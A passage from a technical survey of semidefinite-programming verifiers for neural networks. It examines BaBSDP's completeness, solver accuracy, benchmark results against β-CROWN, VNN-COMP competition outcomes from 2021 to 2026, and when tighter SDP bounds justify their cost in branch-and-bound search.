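In a true evaluation of the network, t is a positive multiple of w·x + 2μz. Neither term decreases as the neuron's input s grows, so a limit on t amounts to a limit on s. Halving the interval for t therefore splits the neuron at some value of s, but usually not at zero, where the ReLU bends.

For z = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, the sum t lies between −0.92 and 1.31. The midpoint, 0.19, corresponds to x = 0.15. The neuron is always active in the right child but still unstable in the left, where x ranges from −1 to 0.15. At x = 0, the root allows an output of up to 0.5. One halving lowers this limit to 0.16, and further halvings of the piece that contains zero lower it to 0.11 and then 0.06. The limit never reaches the correct value, 0, because the bend lies at an irrational fraction (√2 − 1) of the interval, which no sequence of halvings can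 reach. A ReLU split at x = 0 would remove the whole error.

A ReLU split also makes the SDP smaller, because the verifier can remove the fixed neuron. BaBSDP passes only the new intervals for t to a child node and does not update the neurons' ranges, so its SDPs have the same size at every depth. The verifiers described in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) recompute these ranges at every node by bound propagation.

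### Whether the method is complete

Lan and colleagues consider BaBSDP complete because, in principle, it can keep branching until its bound reaches the true minimum. Their theorem only places the bound between LayerSDP's and the true minimum, but a standard argument shows that the bound converges to the true minimum. On an infinite path down the tree, the search halves at least one neuron's interval infinitely often, so that neuron's violation tends to zero. The search always picks the neuron with the largest weighted violation, so the other violations tend to zero too. In the limit, every neuron satisfies its condition and the relaxation is exact.

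Because the bound converges to the true minimum, it becomes positive after finitely many steps if that minimum is positive, which proves the property. No formula limits the number of steps in advance. If the true minimum is negative, the bound stays negative, and only an iteration limit can end the search because BaBSDP never runs the network on an input to look for a counterexample. As published, BaBSDP can prove a property but not refute one, so it is not a complete verifier by the usual definition.

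An easy fix is to run the network at each node on the candidate input included in the SDP's solution. As the violations shrink, the real margin at that input approaches the relaxed one, so the search would eventually find a counterexample whenever the minimum is negative. The search could still run forever when the minimum is exactly zero. Splitting ReLUs avoids this too, because the tree is finite.

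The same choice had come up earlier in quadratic programming. Burer and Vandenbussche (2008), in *A finite branch-and-bound algorithm for nonconvex quadratic programming via semidefinite relaxations*, note that existing methods repeatedly divided a continuous set and so generated infinitely many nodes. They branched instead on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which every optimal solution satisfies and which include products that must equal zero. Each branch sets one factor of such a product to zero, so the number of branching decisions is finite. The linear relaxations at the nodes were unbounded and therefore useless, but the semidefinite ones were bounded, and the search needed few nodes. The ReLU equation z(z − s) = 0 is also a product that must equal zero, so BaBSDP could also use a finite search with SDP bounds.

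### Solver accuracy

Convergence in the limit also assumes that a solver can handle ever narrower intervals. Standard SDP solvers use interior-point methods, which work reliably only if the problem is strictly feasible, meaning at least one allowed matrix has only positive eigenvalues. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found that the SDPs for deeper networks tend to lose strict feasibility. They trained MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer and counted a problem as solved if the solver's upper and lower values agreed to within 10⁻⁶. LayerSDP solved every problem for networks with six layers, 82% for eight and 2% for ten.

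Halving intervals makes this worse. The smallest eigenvalue of any matrix that a node allows is at most P[t²] − P[t]², and each halving divides the largest possible value of this difference by four. After ten halvings of an interval of width 3, that maximum is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The relaxation becomes exact only where the difference is zero, and no strictly feasible matrix exists there.

Ueda and colleagues traced much of the problem to the upper and lower limits on the hidden neurons. Removing these limits let the solver finish every problem with up to twelve layers and loosened the bounds only slightly. BaBSDP instead adds more limits of this kind, in the form of chords.

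BaBSDP uses MOSEK, a commercial solver. Ueda and colleagues decided against MOSEK because its settings permit small violations of the constraints, including the semidefinite one, and they observed a case in which it did not satisfy the equations exactly. These violations matter when a verifier accepts any bound above zero, because a bound of 10⁻⁷ from such a solver is weak evidence that the property holds. Bound propagation gives a valid bound for any choice of slopes and multipliers, apart from rounding errors.

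### What the 2023 tests found

Lan and colleagues tested seven networks on 100 images each. The table gives the share of images proved robust and the average time per image, with the limit set by attacks in the second column:

| Network | Attacks | BaBSDP | LayerSDP | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 94% | 92%, 2,161 s | 91%, 2,036 s | 88%, 8 s |
| MLP-LP | 80% | 80%, 284 s | 80%, 260 s | 80%, 0.1 s |
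| MLP-SDP | 84% | 84%, 6,800 s | 84%, 6,643 s | 76%, 65 s |
| MLP-6×100 | 91% | 80%, 1,379 s | 75%, 1,034 s | 78%, 238 s |
| MLP-9×100 | 86% | 47%, 625 s | 35%, 446 s | 69%, 461 s |
| MLP-6×200 | 96% | 93%, 3,875 s | 92%, 3,180 s | 84%, 190 s |
| CF-3×20 | 20% | 18%, 5,315 s | 17%, 3,663 s | 17%, 0.3 s |

The last network classifies CIFAR-10 images and the others classify MNIST digits. MOSEK ran on a 32-core CPU and β-CROWN on a GPU, so the times reflect the hardware as well as the algorithms. The SDP times include only the solver's running time, not the time to set up each problem.

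BaBSDP proved more images robust than β-CROWN on five of the seven networks. Its clearest successes were on MLP-6×200 and MLP-SDP. On MLP-6×200, it proved nine more images robust but took 20 times as long. On MLP-SDP, it reached the upper bound that attacks set on the number of robust images, while β-CROWN fell eight short. Both methods reached the upper bound on MLP-LP, which was trained to suit the triangle relaxation, but β-CROWN took a tenth of a second and BaBSDP took almost five minutes. On MLP-9×100, BaBSDP proved 22 fewer images robust than β-CROWN and took longer.

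β-CROWN is complete, so an image that it neither proved nor refuted is one on which it stopped early. The tests do not show how many more images it would have proved on MLP-6×200 if it had also been given an hour per image.

The paper's text does not quite match its table. According to the text, BaBSDP beats LayerSDP on MLP-6×100, MLP-9×100 and CF-3×20 and equals it on "the other three benchmarks". There are four others, and the table shows equal results only on MLP-LP and MLP-SDP. On MLP-Adv and MLP-6×200, BaBSDP is one image ahead. A difference of one image in 100 is too small to matter, and the mismatch is another reason not to read much into it.

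### How much of the gain came from branching

LayerSDP does not branch, so its column shows what an SDP bound achieves without search. On MLP-6×200, it verified eight more images than β-CROWN, and BaBSDP added only one more. On MLP-SDP, LayerSDP alone achieved the whole lead. The strong results on these two networks therefore support the semidefinite relaxation but provide almost no evidence about searching with it.

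BaBSDP improved more on LayerSDP on networks where LayerSDP was weaker, verifying five more images on MLP-6×100 and twelve more on MLP-9×100. BaBSDP also adds the chords at the root, so these gains do not come from branching alone. Lan and colleagues give no results for the root relaxation by itself, so the effect of the chords cannot be separated from that of branching.

The running times suggest that BaBSDP branched very little. Each split requires two more SDPs of the same size as the one at the root. On MLP-6×200, BaBSDP took 22% longer than LayerSDP. If all the extra time went into branching, BaBSDP solved an average of 0.22 additional SDPs per verification problem, which is one split for every nine problems. With at most nine rival classes per image, this comes to about one split per image. The same calculation gives about 1.5 splits per image on MLP-6×100 and 1.8 on MLP-9×100.

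Even these estimates may be too high, because the SDP at the root is itself larger than LayerSDP's. Lan and colleagues note that one step of an interior-point solver takes on the order of

n³m + n²m² + m³

operations, where n is the size of the largest matrix and m the number of equality constraints. By their formula, and before the removal of inactive neurons, LayerSDP has 6,394 constraints on MLP-6×200 and the chords add up to 1,000 more. Depending on which term dominates, this makes each step 16% to 55% slower. The larger root problem could account for the entire 22%.

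A search this short is too small to test branch-and-bound properly. β-CROWN had examined hundreds of thousands of branches per property on the Base network. Lan and colleagues mention that the number of iterations can be limited, but they do not report the limit they used or the number of nodes.

The estimates also depend on baseline times, which vary between publications. Lan and colleagues presented IterSDP at the same conference, used the same type of machine and also tested the first 100 images. But they give LayerSDP's time as 1,414 seconds instead of 1,034 on MLP-6×100, and as 145 seconds instead of 260 on MLP-LP. If 1,414 seconds is right, BaBSDP was slightly faster than LayerSDP on MLP-6×100, even though BaBSDP solves at least one larger SDP for each problem.

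IterSDP is also the most direct comparison, because it solves additional SDPs without branching. It verified three more images than BaBSDP on MLP-6×100 and one more on MLP-6×200, but took 2.7 and 1.4 times as long. On MLP-9×100, the two papers list the same result for their different algorithms, 47% in 625 seconds. Two methods are unlikely to take the same average time to the second, even if they verify the same number of images. One of the entries may be a copying error, which makes BaBSDP's gain of twelve images on this network less certain.

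A year earlier, Lan and colleagues had done better still with RLT-SDP, which uses cuts without branching and which the BaBSDP paper does not mention. They verified ten more images than BaBSDP on MLP-6×100 and 23 more on MLP-9×100. Their runs used a different machine and different preactivation bounds, and took longer. On MLP-9×100, RLT-SDP with interval bounds took 17 times as long per image as BaBSDP. Nobody has published a longer BaBSDP run, so it is unknown whether more splits would have closed the gap.

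*Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) studies SDP relaxations for networks with binary weights and activations, and suggests replacing the linear relaxations inside general solvers such as Gurobi with semidefinite ones. It predicts a significant speed-up, especially for large perturbations, if the better bounds take about as long to compute as the linear ones. BaBSDP did not meet this condition. On MLP-6×200, even LayerSDP, which solves only one SDP per problem, took 17 times as long per image as β-CROWN's entire search.

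## What the verification competitions showed, 2020 to 2026

BaBSDP and β-CROWN were hard to compare partly because one ran on a CPU and the other on a GPU. VNN-COMP, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, makes comparisons fairer by running all tools on machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN, which relies on linear bound propagation, won in 2021, 2025 and 2026. None of the 32 tool descriptions in the reports on those three years mentions semidefinite programming. The results therefore show how strong linear methods have become, but they don't compare them with semidefinite methods under the same conditions.

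### Rules and scoring

In 2020, participants ran their own tools and reported the results. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes how the organisers then took over the testing and standardised the file formats. Networks now come in ONNX, a common format for neural networks, and properties come as VNN-LIB files, which state conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) notes that participants must also choose their tools' settings before the final test sets become public.

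In 2025 and 2026, each team could choose one of three rented cloud machines:

| Machine | Virtual CPU cores | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none |

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The proposer of a benchmark sets the time limits, which should total no more than six hours, for example 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each or six of one hour each. Two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this total. The average time limit in the regular track, the main part of the 2026 competition, was about 141 seconds. Benchmarks enter this track if at least half of the participants vote for them, and the others go into an extended track.

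A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The correct answer is usually unknown in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080.

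In 2021, the fastest tool on an instance earned two extra points and the second fastest earned one. The organisers dropped this bonus in 2025, so a tool's running time no longer affects its score as long as it finishes within the time limit.

### The leading tools

Twelve teams competed in 2021 on eight scored benchmarks, for a maximum of 800 points. α,β-CROWN won with 779.7. VeriNet came second with 705.0 without using a GPU, although Bak and colleagues observed that GPU tools generally did better. ERAN scored 643.4 and OVAL 581.8, but their order depended on how the organisers corrected for start-up time, so both received third place.

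Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during testing. There were 16 benchmarks in the regular track and nine in the extended track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives two sets of scores for the regular track, because rounding errors can make a counterexample valid on one machine and invalid on another. One set requires an exact violation of the property, and the other allows a tolerance of one millionth:

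| Tool | Main approach | Exact check | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bound propagation | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning, as in logic solvers | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 |
| CORA | zonotopes | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | star sets | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | star sets | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | sampling and local search | 593.3 | 529.0 |

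Zonotopes and star sets are geometric shapes that enclose all the values a layer can produce.

With the tolerance, α,β-CROWN had or tied for the best result on all 16 benchmarks. Under the exact check, it lost points mainly on CIFAR-100, where NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 instances. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong answers. α,β-CROWN also had or tied for the best result on eight of the nine extended benchmarks.

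Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition, which had 24 regular benchmarks. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0 out of 2,400, ahead of Vibecheck (2,278.6), PyRAT (1,813.6) and NeuralSAT (1,725.5). α,β-CROWN also scored the full 600 points in the extended track.

These scores measure whole tools, including their attacks and reliability. On SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers to Vibecheck's 53 but ranked lower because it gave one wrong answer. Another tool, Agate, finished with zero points, largely because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

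### Whether anyone entered an SDP verifier

The 32 descriptions cover 12 tools from 2021, seven from 2025 and 13 from 2026. They mention linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, LP and MILP solvers, clause learning and attacks, but no SDPs. It is unclear whether NV.jl used SDPs in 2021, because the toolbox contains many verification algorithms and its description does not specify which ones the team ran. NV.jl entered only two benchmarks and scored 48.1 points. The descriptions do not cover the competitions of 2020 or 2022 to 2024.

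Some competing tools used other bounds tighter than the triangle relaxation. In 2021, OVAL used De Palma and colleagues' active sets on harder properties, and ERAN used multi-neuron relaxations. α,β-CROWN now adds cutting planes and can use a MILP solver on smaller networks.

Some researchers who developed SDP verifiers entered the competitions with other methods. In 2021, Alessio Lomuscio, a co-author of BaBSDP, was on the team for VeriNet, which used linear programs inside branch-and-bound. He and Panagiotis Kouvaros, a co-author of LayerSDP, also entered Venus, which used MILP. These choices are only weak evidence of what the researchers thought of SDPs, because LayerSDP came out that same year and BaBSDP two years later.

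### Possible reasons for the absence

The competition reports do not explain why no SDP verifier took part, but the rules and benchmarks suggest some reasons, most clearly the short time limits. One benchmark in 2021 included an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 200 neurons, the same architecture as the 9×200 network in Batten and colleagues' tests. The competition allowed five minutes per image, about a sixth of the time LayerSDP had needed on average.

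The rules allow longer time limits. At BaBSDP's average speed on MLP-6×200, a six-hour benchmark could include five images. It would count as much as any other benchmark, but five images would give only a rough comparison.

Network size rules out SDPs on some benchmarks but not on others. The largest image classifier, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, is far too large for any SDP solver. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 neurons, and those in a sentence classification benchmark have 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. An SDP for one of these sentence classifiers needs a matrix with 159 rows.

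On these small networks, however, an SDP verifier could at best tie with α,β-CROWN, which settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances and all 1,080 sentence classification instances in both 2025 and 2026. Many instances do not require branching. In 2026, SuperSimple, a baseline tool that runs an attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without any search, settled 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances.

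A tighter bound could help only on instances that the linear tools leave open. In 2026, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 209 regular instances:

| Benchmark | Networks | Average limit | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | small vision transformers | 100 s | 77 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual | 100 s | 40 of 200 |
| CORA | fully connected | 30 s | 28 of 180 |
| TinyImageNet | residual | 100 s | 23 of 200 |
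| Certified training | convolutional | 360 s | 22 of 60 |
| Traffic signs | binary | 480 s | 9 of 45 |
| YOLO | object detection | 300 s | 6 of 72 |
| Four others | various | various | 4 |

Most of these networks are large or contain operations other than ReLU. The ReLU formulation can represent convolutions, since they are linear maps, but transformers need additional constraints. Researchers have studied SDP relaxations for binary networks, but the traffic sign networks have roughly a million or more parameters. Only the CORA networks closely resemble those on which SDP verifiers have performed well.

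This variety would lower an SDP verifier's ranking, but the verifier could still enter because tools can skip benchmarks. Bright, which supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, finished seventh in 2026. The hardware is not an obstacle either, since teams can choose a machine with 64 virtual cores and no GPU. Teams can also use commercial solvers, and several tools use Gurobi.

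An SDP verifier would need extra components to do well. Counterexamples made up 1,182 of the 3,164 instances that α,β-CROWN settled in the 2026 regular track, and BaBSDP as published cannot find any. Adding a standard attack would fill much of this gap, since SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples that way. The small constraint violations that Ueda and colleagues observed in MOSEK are a more serious risk. If one of them led to a false proof, and another tool found a valid counterexample, the penalty would cancel 15 correct answers.

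Engineering effort probably mattered too. A large team built α,β-CROWN over several years of research. But two people built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and it came second in 2026 with 97% of the winner's score. This suggests that building a competitive tool now takes much less work. It does not show that an SDP verifier could do equally well, because Vibecheck uses mostly established methods, including linear bounds and GPU branch-and-bound.

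### What the competition has not tested

The 28 unsettled CORA instances would be a good starting point for comparing α,β-CROWN directly with an SDP verifier, with an hour per instance for each. The benchmark's time limit was deliberately short to encourage fast verification, so a longer one would be a fairer test of tight bounds. The networks have seven layers of 250 neurons, similar to the 6×200 network on which LayerSDP did well with just over half an hour per image. Some of the 28 properties may be false, in which case no bound could prove them.

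Results on the certified training benchmark suggest that linear methods would leave some properties undecided even with longer time limits. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties for up to 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of them timed out. SDPs are harder to apply to these convolutional networks than to the CORA networks, but the timeouts show that better bounds are still needed.

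The competition also provides little evidence about ℓ2 balls, for which the disc example showed a clear advantage for SDPs. The benchmark descriptions from 2021, 2025 and 2026 name no norm other than ℓ∞, and most of the other input sets are also boxes. This is partly because the file format, VNN-LIB 1.0, could not express linear constraints that combine several inputs or the quadratic constraint that defines a ball. Proposers sometimes worked around such limits by adding layers to the network. VNN-LIB 2.0, introduced in 2026, supports nonlinear operations, so a benchmark can now describe a ball directly.

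Whether such a benchmark appears depends largely on who takes part, because participants propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 25 used in 2025. An SDP team could propose small networks with long time limits or ℓ2 input sets, but it would need votes from at least half of the participants to get them into the regular track.

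## When a tighter bound repays its cost at each node

A branch-and-bound search takes as long as its number of nodes multiplied by the average time per node. Suppose a search needs N nodes at c seconds each with linear bounds, and M nodes at C seconds each with semidefinite bounds. The SDP is the faster choice when

N/M > C/c

The ratio C/c is the break-even point, and published times suggest it is very high. LayerSDP took 3,180 seconds per image on the 6×200 network, or about 350 seconds for each of up to nine rival classes. β-CROWN took about 0.44 milliseconds per branch on the Base network. At those speeds, one SDP would have to replace roughly 800,000 linear nodes to break even. The networks and machines differ, so only the order of magnitude is informative. β-CROWN averaged about 510,000 branches per search on Base, so even an SDP that settled every property at the root would have been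 slower on average.

The average doesn't show the properties on which β-CROWN timed out. At its speed on Base, β-CROWN processes more than eight million branches in an hour, so a 350-second SDP that replaces all of them saves more than 50 minutes. It therefore matters which properties need trees that large.

### Ten neurons on a ball

The two-neuron problem on the disc extends to ten neurons and shows how the size of the tree depends on the margin. The task is to prove that

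T − ReLU(x₁) − … − ReLU(x₁₀) > 0

everywhere on the unit ball in ten dimensions, where T is a constant. The sum of the ReLUs is largest when every input equals 1/√10, and it then equals √10, or 3.162. The property holds for any larger T.

As on the disc, each input ranges from −1 to 1, and the upper side of each triangle is (x + 1)/2. Consider a node at which a neurons are active, r are still unsplit and the rest are inactive. Its linear function has the constant T − r/2, a coefficient of −1 for each active neuron and a coefficient of −1/2 for each unsplit one. The minimum on the ball is the constant minus the length of the coefficient vector:

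T − r/2 − √(a + r/4)

At the root, this is T − 6.581. A smaller T requires splits, and by symmetry it does not matter which neuron the verifier splits first. Counting the nodes whose parents have bounds of zero or less gives the size of each tree:

| T | True minimum | Linear nodes | Levels | Nodes in the largest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 3.438 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.5 | 2.338 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
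| 4.5 | 1.338 | 95 | 8 | 32 |
| 3.5 | 0.338 | 445 | 11 | 128 |
| 3.2 | 0.038 | 657 | 11 | 198 |

The SDP needs one node in every row. As on the disc, the squares of the ten relaxed outputs sum to at most 1, so the outputs sum to at most √10 and the bound equals the true minimum. At T = 6.6 this saves no nodes. At T = 3.5 the SDP breaks even when its one node takes as long as 445 linear nodes.

That figure applies when the verifier bounds one node at a time. A GPU can bound a whole level of the tree in one batch, since the largest level at T = 3.5 has 128 nodes and Xu and colleagues used batches of up to 400. The search then takes 11 batches. If a batch takes about as long as a single node, the break-even ratio in elapsed time falls from 445 to about 11, although the GPU still does the arithmetic for all 445 nodes.

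Batching helps less once a level of the tree has more nodes than a batch can hold. With 20 neurons and T = 4.95, which exceeds the largest sum by the same proportion as 3.5 does with ten, every node in the first 13 levels stays open. The tree therefore has at least 16,383 nodes, which take at least 41 batches of 400. With 40 neurons and T = 7, it has at least 2.1 billion nodes, which would take about 11 days at β-CROWN's speed on Base. An SDP that takes several minutes would be much faster in that case.

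This example suits the SDP unusually well, because the ball couples all the inputs and a single layer leaves no errors to build up.

### Why one SDP takes so long

The ten-neuron problem has a matrix of n = 21 rows and m = 32 constraints. Lan and colleagues' formula for interior-point solvers, n³m + n²m² + m³, gives about 780,000 operations for one step. A linear bound takes a few dozen operations, so the bounds at all 445 nodes take fewer than 20,000 in total. At T = 3.5, a general-purpose SDP solver would therefore be slower than branching with linear bounds, even if the linear bounds were computed without a GPU.

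Memory grows as n² + m², and m is usually much larger than n. LayerSDP has 6,394 constraints on the 6×200 network, and a full matrix of that size takes about 330 megabytes in double precision. On 9×100, a tenth of the RLT cuts would need 16 gigabytes, and all 445,200 of them would need 1.6 terabytes. A 24-gigabyte GPU could hold about 70 of the 330-megabyte matrices but only one of the 16-gigabyte ones. Solvers can save memory by exploiting zeros, but these memory requirements may explain why nobody bounds hundreds of nodes at once with interior-point SDPs.

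Parallel search on ordinary processors helps to some extent. In tests reported by Pfetsch (2020) in *Solving Mixed-Integer SDPs*, a solver that distributes subtrees over several threads took 122 seconds on average with one thread and 33 seconds with 16, but was slightly slower with 32 threads than with 16. Boyer and colleagues point to new SDP solvers that run on GPUs, which could change these figures.

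An SDP verifier also needs a method for computing preactivation bounds. Computing them with SDPs would take two per neuron, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. The 6×200 network has 1,000 hidden neurons, so a full update could take 2,000 SDPs, or about eight days at 350 seconds each. Problems for the early layers are smaller and stable neurons need no update, but even a small fraction of that time is too much for one node. BaBSDP instead computes the bounds only once, using bound propagation.

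### Restarting from a parent's solution

When a mixed-integer linear solver splits a node, it restarts the simplex method from the parent's optimal solution, which often needs only a few corrections. Interior-point methods for SDPs cannot easily do the same, because they must start from matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive, and an optimal SDP solution normally has some zero eigenvalues.

Pfetsch compared several remedies in SCIP-SDP, an open-source solver for SDPs with integer variables, on 320 problems:

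| Starting point at a child node | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard start, ignoring the parent | 288 | 117 s |
| Parent's solution, unchanged | 127 | 794 s |
| Parent's solution, averaged with a multiple of the identity matrix | 288 | 105 s |
| Parent's solution, with small eigenvalues raised | 285 | 113 s |
| Parent's eigenvectors, with new eigenvalues from a linear program | 282 | 175 s |

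The best method reduced the running time by 10%. Reusing the eigenvectors reduced solver iterations by 26%, more than any other method in the table, but solving the extra linear programs took longer than the iterations they saved would have.

BaBSDP solves its SDPs with MOSEK. Michal Adamaszek said on the solver's user forum that its conic optimiser does not exploit a warm start (thanh tu, 2026, *Warm start in Mosek*). BaBSDP therefore solves both children of every node from scratch, while β-CROWN continues from the parent's slopes and multipliers.

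Splitting can also make the SDP harder to solve. An inactive ReLU has z = 0, so the diagonal entry P[z²] must be zero, and a matrix with a zero on its diagonal cannot have only positive eigenvalues. Deleting the neuron's row and column removes this obstacle. More generally, Gally, Pfetsch and Ulbrich (2016) proved in *A Framework for Solving Mixed-Integer Semidefinite Programs* that subproblems inherit strong duality, meaning that the SDP and its dual still have the same optimal value. But Pfetsch gives an example in which, after one inequality is added, the solver can approach the optimal value but never reach it.

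How much a lack of strict feasibility matters depends on the solver. In Pfetsch's tests on relaxations without it, SDPA failed 30% of the time, while MOSEK returned a result almost every time. However, Ueda and colleagues found that MOSEK's results may slightly violate the constraints.

### A valid bound from an inexact solution

A verifier can repair a slightly wrong SDP solution by using the dual multipliers. Write the SDP as minimising ⟨C, P⟩ subject to ⟨Aₖ, P⟩ = bₖ for every k, where ⟨C, P⟩ means the sum of the products of matching entries. Any choice of multipliers yₖ defines a matrix

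Z = C − Σₖ yₖAₖ

and every allowed P then satisfies

⟨C, P⟩ = Σₖ bₖyₖ + ⟨Z, P⟩

If Z is positive semidefinite, the last term cannot be negative, so the sum of the bₖyₖ is a valid lower bound even if the multipliers are not optimal.

An inexact solver may return multipliers for which the smallest eigenvalue of Z is slightly negative, say −δ. The last term is then at least −δ times the trace of P, the sum of its diagonal entries. Verification problems come with a limit on the trace, because every neuron has a known range. If Γ is 1 plus the largest possible square of each input and neuron value, then

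Σₖ bₖyₖ − δΓ

is a valid bound. (SCIP-SDP uses the same connection in reverse. When a relaxation causes trouble, it adds a multiple of the identity matrix to one problem, which limits the trace in the dual.) For inequality constraints, the verifier must also set any multiplier with the wrong sign to zero before it computes Z, and it must round δ upwards.

On MNIST, 784 pixels between 0 and 1 contribute up to 784 to Γ, so an eigenvalue of −10⁻⁸ lowers the bound by roughly 10⁻⁵. This correction is enough to wipe out a reported margin of 10⁻⁷, but not one of 0.01. *Enabling Research through the SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2023) notes that even SCIP-SDP, a mature solver, can in rare cases produce a bound on the wrong side of a known solution's value.

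The ten-neuron problem has a certificate that anyone can check by hand. For any μ > 0, every true evaluation satisfies

T − Σzᵢ = T − (1 + 10μ²)/(2μ) + [Σ(zᵢ − μ)² + Σ(xᵢ − zᵢ)² + 1 − Σxᵢ²]/(2μ)

Expanding the squares and using the ReLU equation zᵢ² = xᵢzᵢ confirms this. Everything in the square brackets is non-negative on the ball, so T − (1 + 10μ²)/(2μ) is a valid bound. The bound is tightest at μ = 0.316, where it equals T − 3.162. A rough guess of μ = 0.25 gives T − 3.25, which still proves the property at T = 3.5.

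A child node can also inherit its parent's multipliers, as in β-CROWN, with the multipliers for the new constraints set to zero. An interior-point solver cannot start from them, but a verifier can keep the bound they give or improve it with gradient steps.

### Using an SDP only at the root

An SDP can save the most nodes at the top of the tree. In the ten-neuron problem at T = 3.5, an SDP at the root replaces all 445 nodes. After the first split, the verifier needs two SDPs, which replace subtrees of 269 and 175 nodes. With each further level, the number of nodes an SDP can replace falls by about half on average, while the SDP shrinks only gradually. This favours solving one SDP at the root and passing its results to a faster search.

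One way to pass it on is through cuts. Semidefiniteness requires vᵀPv ≥ 0 for every vector v, and for a fixed v this is a linear inequality in the entries of P. The eigenvectors of Z from the root SDP provide enough of these inequalities for a linear program to reach the same bound. In the ten-neuron problem there are 20:

P[zᵢ²] − 2μP[zᵢ] + μ² ≥ 0 and P[xᵢ²] − 2P[xᵢzᵢ] + P[zᵢ²] ≥ 0

With μ = 0.316, the ReLU equations and the ball condition, the cuts give T − 3.162 without any semidefinite constraint. But the linear program needs variables for the products, and current bound propagation methods don't have these variables. The cuts also reproduce only the root's bound, and a child node may need new cuts. Pfetsch cites a theorem that some SDPs need exponentially many linear inequalities to describe their whole feasible set.

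Linear inequalities can also help without an SDP, so an SDP at the root has to improve on what they achieve. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) derived the tightest possible formulation, using one binary variable, of a single ReLU with several bounded inputs. It has exponentially many inequalities, so the solver adds only those that the current solution violates. This made a leading mixed-integer solver seven times as fast on smaller verification problems. On harder ones, a few rounds of inequalities nearly matched the solver's own bounds in orders of magnitude less time.

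A root SDP can also fix the states of individual neurons by a technique called dual fixing. Suppose the SDP includes a binary variable for each unstable neuron and gives a lower bound of −0.2 on the margin. If one neuron's variable is a and the multiplier on the constraint a ≥ 0 is 0.5, the margin is at least −0.2 + 0.5a for every allowed input. A counterexample needs a margin of at most zero, so a ≤ 0.4, and since a is binary, a = 0. The verifier can therefore treat this neuron as inactive throughout the tree. In SCIP-SDP, dual fixing reduced the number of nodes by 9% and the running time by 23%, although the solver applies it during the search and the results are for problems unrelated to neural networks.

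A third option keeps the products but makes them convex. In the identity for ten neurons, dropping the term 1 − Σxᵢ² leaves a convex quadratic function that never exceeds the true margin on the ball. The minimum of this function is the SDP's bound. A mixed-integer quadratic solver could minimise such a function at every node. *SDP-quality bounds via convex quadratic relaxations for global optimization* (2021) proves that, for certain mixed-integer quadratic programs, a convex quadratic relaxation can match an SDP bound if the SDP has a strictly feasible solution. The SDPs for deep networks often lack one, so this option looks more promising for shallow networks.

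### Using SDPs only where linear bounds fail

A verifier can also save SDPs for the inputs that a faster method leaves open. If the fast method takes c seconds and leaves a share q of inputs undecided, the average time per input is

c + qC

where C is now the time the SDP method takes per input. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, and their co-authors build a verifier on this idea. It runs a linear relaxation first and turns to the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues only if the linear bound fails. They tested it on two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons at ε = 0.1:

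| Network | Linear relaxation | SDP alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with an SDP-based method | 42% | 88%, 329 min | 88%, 191 min |
| Trained with an LP-based method | 82% | 88%, 329 min | 88%, 59 min |

The cascade certified as many inputs as the SDP alone and saved 42% and 82% of the time. These savings exactly match the shares of inputs that the linear relaxation certified, and the cascade's reported times equal the remaining shares, 58% and 18%, multiplied by 329 minutes. The times are therefore not independent evidence of how long the SDP takes on the harder inputs. The table also lists the same SDP time for two different networks.

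Leaving out constraints saved even more time. On the first network, an SDP with fewer constraints also certified 88% of the inputs and took 152 minutes, less than the cascade with the full SDP. Using this smaller SDP as the cascade's second stage would reduce the average to about 88 minutes, if it takes as long on the open inputs as on the others.

The cascade can also certify more inputs than either method alone. In one test with larger perturbations, the linear relaxation certified 14% of inputs, the SDP 22% and the combination 36%. Since 14 and 22 add up to 36, the SDP must have failed to certify every input that the linear relaxation certified. Maleki and Adibi attribute such failures to the SDP solver not converging, which is another reason to try the linear relaxation first.

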